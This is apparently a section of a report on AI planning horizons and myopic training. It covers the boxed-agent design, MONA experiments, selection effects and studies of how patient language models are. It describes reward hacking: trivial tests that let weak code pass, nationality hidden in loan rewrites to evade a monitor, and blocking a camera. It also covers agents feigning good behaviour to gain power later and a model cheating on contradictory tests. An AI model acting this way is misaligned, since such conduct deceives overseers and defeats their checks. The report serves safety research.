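METR's "time horizon" measures ability. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 12-hour figure is more useful.

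This figure doesn't measure how far into the future a model's goals extend. A builder can spend two years on a house and care only about each Friday's pay, and someone who can't concentrate for ten minutes may worry about her grandchildren's old age.

### Ending the episode before power can pay

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent to maximize reward only within the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and sets all remaining rewards to zero.

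The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then, every reward the agent counts is fixed, so power outside the room is worth nothing to it. A limit on the number of steps alone wouldn't achieve this.

The agent may still have reason to seek power inside the room. If twenty steps remain and it expects a reward of 0.8 at each, it loses 16 in expected reward when the operator opens the door, so it has an incentive to persuade her to stay.

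A subtler problem is that the agent has to learn where its rewards come from, and it might learn the wrong thing. It could hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen, as long as nobody has ever altered the memory. If the agent believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting something in the outside world that would later change the stored number.

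Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory use. The agent considers many models of the world and gives less initial weight to those that use more memory to compute what happens during an episode. A model uses less memory if it treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. An agent that plans with such a model has no reason to influence the outside world.

Their proof that the agent ends up with a harmless model relies on several assumptions:

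- The agent's initial beliefs give some probability to the true description of its environment, and to the true behaviour of a human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent's rewards depend on the outside effects of its actions in the same episode needs more memory than the true model does.
- No information leaves the closed room, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

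If these assumptions hold, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases. The theorem doesn't bound how many episodes this takes, so it doesn't guarantee that the early ones are safe. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, whom it consults less and less. But nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

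The assumption about memory has some indirect support. Among agents that scored above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This makes the assumption plausible, but the leaderboard covers simple control tasks and games, which are very different from modeling the whole world.

The agent's reward also depends on whether its answer convinces the operator, even if the answer is false. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because operators can discover a bad answer later and come back better prepared. That is reasonable unless someone has already acted on the answer in a way that can't be undone.

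### Letting an overseer look ahead

The boxed agent can still plan across a whole episode. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon to a single step. It uses a form of *myopic training*, in which an action gets no credit for rewards it causes later. To make up for this, an overseer adds an approval score to the reward at each step, based on how useful she expects the action to be for the rest of the task.

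In the forest example from the start of this report, cleared land yields 50 in the first period and the standing forest yields 30, so an agent with γ = 0 clears the forest. Suppose an overseer adds her estimates of the second-period yields to these figures, 80 for cleared land and 110 for the forest. The totals are now 130 and 140, so the agent preserves the forest and keeps an option open, even though it gives no weight to the second period itself. If the overseer thought the forest would yield only 95 in the second period, the agent would clear it.

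A myopic agent rewarded for an overseer's approval may keep options open, but only those whose value the overseer recognises. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent follows the best long-term policy if the approval score is ideal. It would also gather resources if the overseer approved of that.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

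In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness, and the reward for the program depended on passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. With MONA, easy tests brought no extra reward, because the tests got no credit for the program's later success. The model earned less of the reward the experiment measured but did better on separate high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training ten times with each method.

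In the second, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the sign of her cash flow only 70% of the time. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to encode the nationality in the rewrite. For example, one described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The monitor, which looked for mentions of nationality, rarely flagged a rewrite. MONA models scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect their results.

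The third was a small grid world. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Without discounting, the agent gains from blocking the camera if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With an optimisation horizon of one step and good approval scores, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. If the approval scores were noisy, though, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

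MONA's drawback is that an overseer won't approve of an excellent plan if she can't see the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it. For this reason, and because reward hacking currently does limited harm, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

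The approval also has to come from the overseer's judgement, not results. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The model being trained learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy picked up the hint. So the hack returned, even though the training was still myopic.

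MONA also does not prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm, which might be very small for a very capable system. Lengthening the horizon slightly also has unpredictable effects. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

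### How selection can lengthen a horizon

A developer can set an agent's discount factor, γ, to 0 and still get an agent that invests in the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. If the agent cooperates, it loses 0.5 immediately and gains 1 at the next step. Cooperation therefore breaks even at γ = 0.5, so an agent with γ = 0 should always defect.

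With a standard learning method and γ = 0, agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many agents then cooperated, even though each still learned with γ = 0. Those that had cooperated earlier were earning more reward, so they were more likely to be copied. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

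Some learners cooperated without any such selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually cooperates tends to earn 0, the reward for cooperating twice in a row, while one that usually defects tends to earn −0.5. The estimates don't depend on the previous move, so the agent may credit its current move with a reward that the previous one produced.

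A similar effect appeared in a simulated news service. Its recommender was supposed to predict what users would click, but its recommendations also changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate and sped up both changes. A recommender can evidently become more accurate by making its users more predictable, even if its designers only wanted it to learn what users already like.

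Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own investment. This greatly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although some combinations of settings still left it as high as 20%. The method didn't work well in the news simulation.

These were tiny learners in artificial environments, and the prisoner's dilemma agent had only one adjustable number. The experiments show that this can happen, but they don't show how often it happens in large models. But AI developers also select among trained models. If a company trains ten versions of an agent with γ = 0 and keeps the one that earns the most over a month, the company is favouring long-term results regardless of the discount factor. Choosing between MONA agents in this way could bring back some of the behaviour that MONA is meant to prevent.

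### Goals that outlast the episode

Even without such selection, a system's goals may reach beyond the episodes it trained on. A coding agent trained on hour-long tasks might aim to pass the tests at the end of the hour, or to write software that works well for years. If good code serves both goals, training does not push the agent towards the short-term one.

Carlsmith calls a goal that extends past the end of the episode a beyond-episode goal. He worries most about an agent that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Such an agent would earn high rewards in every episode, so a short episode wouldn't expose it.

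Training can sometimes remove goals that extend beyond the episode. If some tasks let the agent give up reward now for something after the episode, an agent that does so earns less, and training will discourage whatever led it to make that trade. This works only if the training tasks offer such trades and the agent makes them. An agent that understood the purpose of the training might decline them and so keep its goals.

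The boxed agent avoids this problem because its algorithm searches for the plan that earns the most in the present episode. A neural network's code doesn't specify such a search, and its goals, if it has any, emerge from training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs, though nobody rewards them for the whole paragraph. They also say that MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step hacks but can't guarantee that an agent won't attempt them. For example, if developers have given a model a lasting character, that character may have its own aims.

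### Would a language model rather have the money now?

Researchers have tried to measure how patient language models are by giving them hypothetical choices about money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between $1,000 now and a sum of $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the sum that a model would value the same as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, a dollar after that delay has a weight of 0.5 relative to a dollar now.

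A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's discount weights closely, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size while the exponential fit got worse. The shape of the curve alone doesn't support the paper's conclusion that larger models give considerable weight to the future. For example, a hyperbolic discounter with weights of 1/(1 + t), where t is in months, gives a reward 60 months away a weight of 0.016, while an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 per month gives it 0.55. The main analysis also leaves out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

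In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models the Kirby questionnaire, which psychologists designed for people. It offers 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, from which researchers estimate k in 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic weight given to a reward t days away. The models' k was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. A reward loses half its value after 77 days when k is 0.013 and after 200 days when k is 0.005. By this measure, the models were three to eight times more patient than people. Asking models to reason before answering had inconsistent effects, making one small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

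Other results suggest that many models have no stable preference to measure. If a model discounts sensibly, it should choose to wait more often when the reward is larger and less often when the delay is longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that the choices of most models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't fit this pattern.

The horizon a model shows also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, measured how much a model's choices change between prompts that emphasise the future and prompts that emphasise the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future. This responsiveness may help an assistant adapt to its user, but it makes the model's answers poor evidence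 that it has a horizon of its own.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave the Kirby questionnaire to seven recent models, 30 times in each of five conditions. Telling a model it was under pressure multiplied its k by 2.8 in a fresh conversation and by 12.6 if the model had already answered the questions once. If a model starts with a k of 0.002, a reward loses half its value after 500 days. The fresh prompt would shorten that to 179 days, and the follow-up to 40. Perhaps a model that sees the questions again after a remark about pressure infers that the user expects different answers. Ozer and Nti likewise conclude that the models respond to cues in the conversation and don't have a stable trait.

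### From answers to actions

Even a consistent answer about money might not tell us how a model will act. A model can't spend $1,000, and it may give the answer it considers sensible for a person. A sensible person would compare the offer with the interest rate at her bank, so her answer doesn't necessarily show how much she cares about next year. A model might also recommend waiting six months for money and still take the quickest way to pass a test.

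*Utility Engineering* suggests that models' stated preferences can match their free choices only loosely. Its researchers first estimated how highly models rated various outcomes, then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-rated outcome a little over 60% of the time, more often than smaller models did. The models only described these choices and did not have to act on them.

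Ozer and Nti compared what models say with what they do, though they studied shortcuts rather than patience. When models answered as themselves, they chose a shortcut in only 1 of 700 imaginary workplace dilemmas. Five of the models then worked on 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never endorsed a shortcut in the dilemmas, cheated in 86% of its attempts at the tasks, while two Claude models never cheated.

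In this experiment, telling models that they had failed repeatedly or might be shut down had no clear effect on cheating after Ozer and Nti corrected for the number of comparisons. So pressure made models sound much less patient about money but didn't reliably change what they did. In a later set of 280 attempts, Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, and no model cheated. The cheating may therefore have come more from unclear instructions than from a preference for quick rewards.

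A model may also fail to act on a horizon that someone gives it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models either $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and told them to judge the result by a deadline. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time. Yet Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order of the choices. Of 30 models, only some of the leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models reached that level with a simple rule that failed for longer deadlines.

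Developers might instead change a model's horizon by altering its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found parts of Qwen3-4B that affect whether it prefers earlier or later rewards. Adding a fixed pattern to the activity in one of its middle layers raised the odds that it would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. The opposite pattern pushed it towards short-term answers. But stronger patterns made its writing worse, and the researchers tested only this one small model. They call the evidence suggestive, and it doesn't show that an agent altered this way would stay short-sighted through a long task.

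### Why developers might lengthen the horizon, or shorten it

Customers want AI systems that can finish long projects. METR's time horizon rose from under four hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later. A customer who gives an agent a 12-hour job will usually judge it by the finished product, and the simplest way to train for that is to reward the finished product. MONA requires an overseer to judge every step, and the agent may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

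A long project doesn't strictly require a system with long-term goals, as Carlsmith's example of the billion-dollar business plan shows. But a developer who avoids building such systems for safety reasons may fall behind competitors who build them.

A short horizon can also improve performance, so developers have a reason to choose one even if they aren't thinking about safety. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) studies agents that learn from limited data and can't see everything about their situation. A low discount factor may make such an agent neglect something that matters later, but it also reduces errors from predicting distant rewards. If each predicted reward may be off by 0.1, the errors can add up to 1 at γ = 0.9 and to 10 at γ = 0.99.

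As the discount factor γ rises, the best policy eventually stops changing. Lefebvre and Durand estimated the value at which this happens for 10,000 random environments with ten states each. They then merged states so that the ten looked to the agent like only eight, six, four, two or one. The fewer states the agent could distinguish, the lower this value tended to be. When all the states looked the same, the agent lost nothing by using γ = 0.

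They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. With accurate sensors, the agents did best at a discount factor (γ) of 0.98, the highest tested. With a little sensor noise, some lower values gave better results than 0.98. With a lot of noise, the agents failed at every discount factor.

These are small problems, and the advantage of a short horizon may disappear when an agent has better sensors or more data. Lefebvre and Durand also judge success by long-term reward, so they lower the discount factor in training only where this increases that reward. A developer who followed their advice would raise the discount factor again as soon as a higher one produced more long-term reward.

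Their result is consistent with the earlier finding that an agent has more reason to keep options open when it can't see where its choices lead. The agent in that finding would learn more before it had to choose, while an agent to which every state looks the same never finds out which option is the good one.
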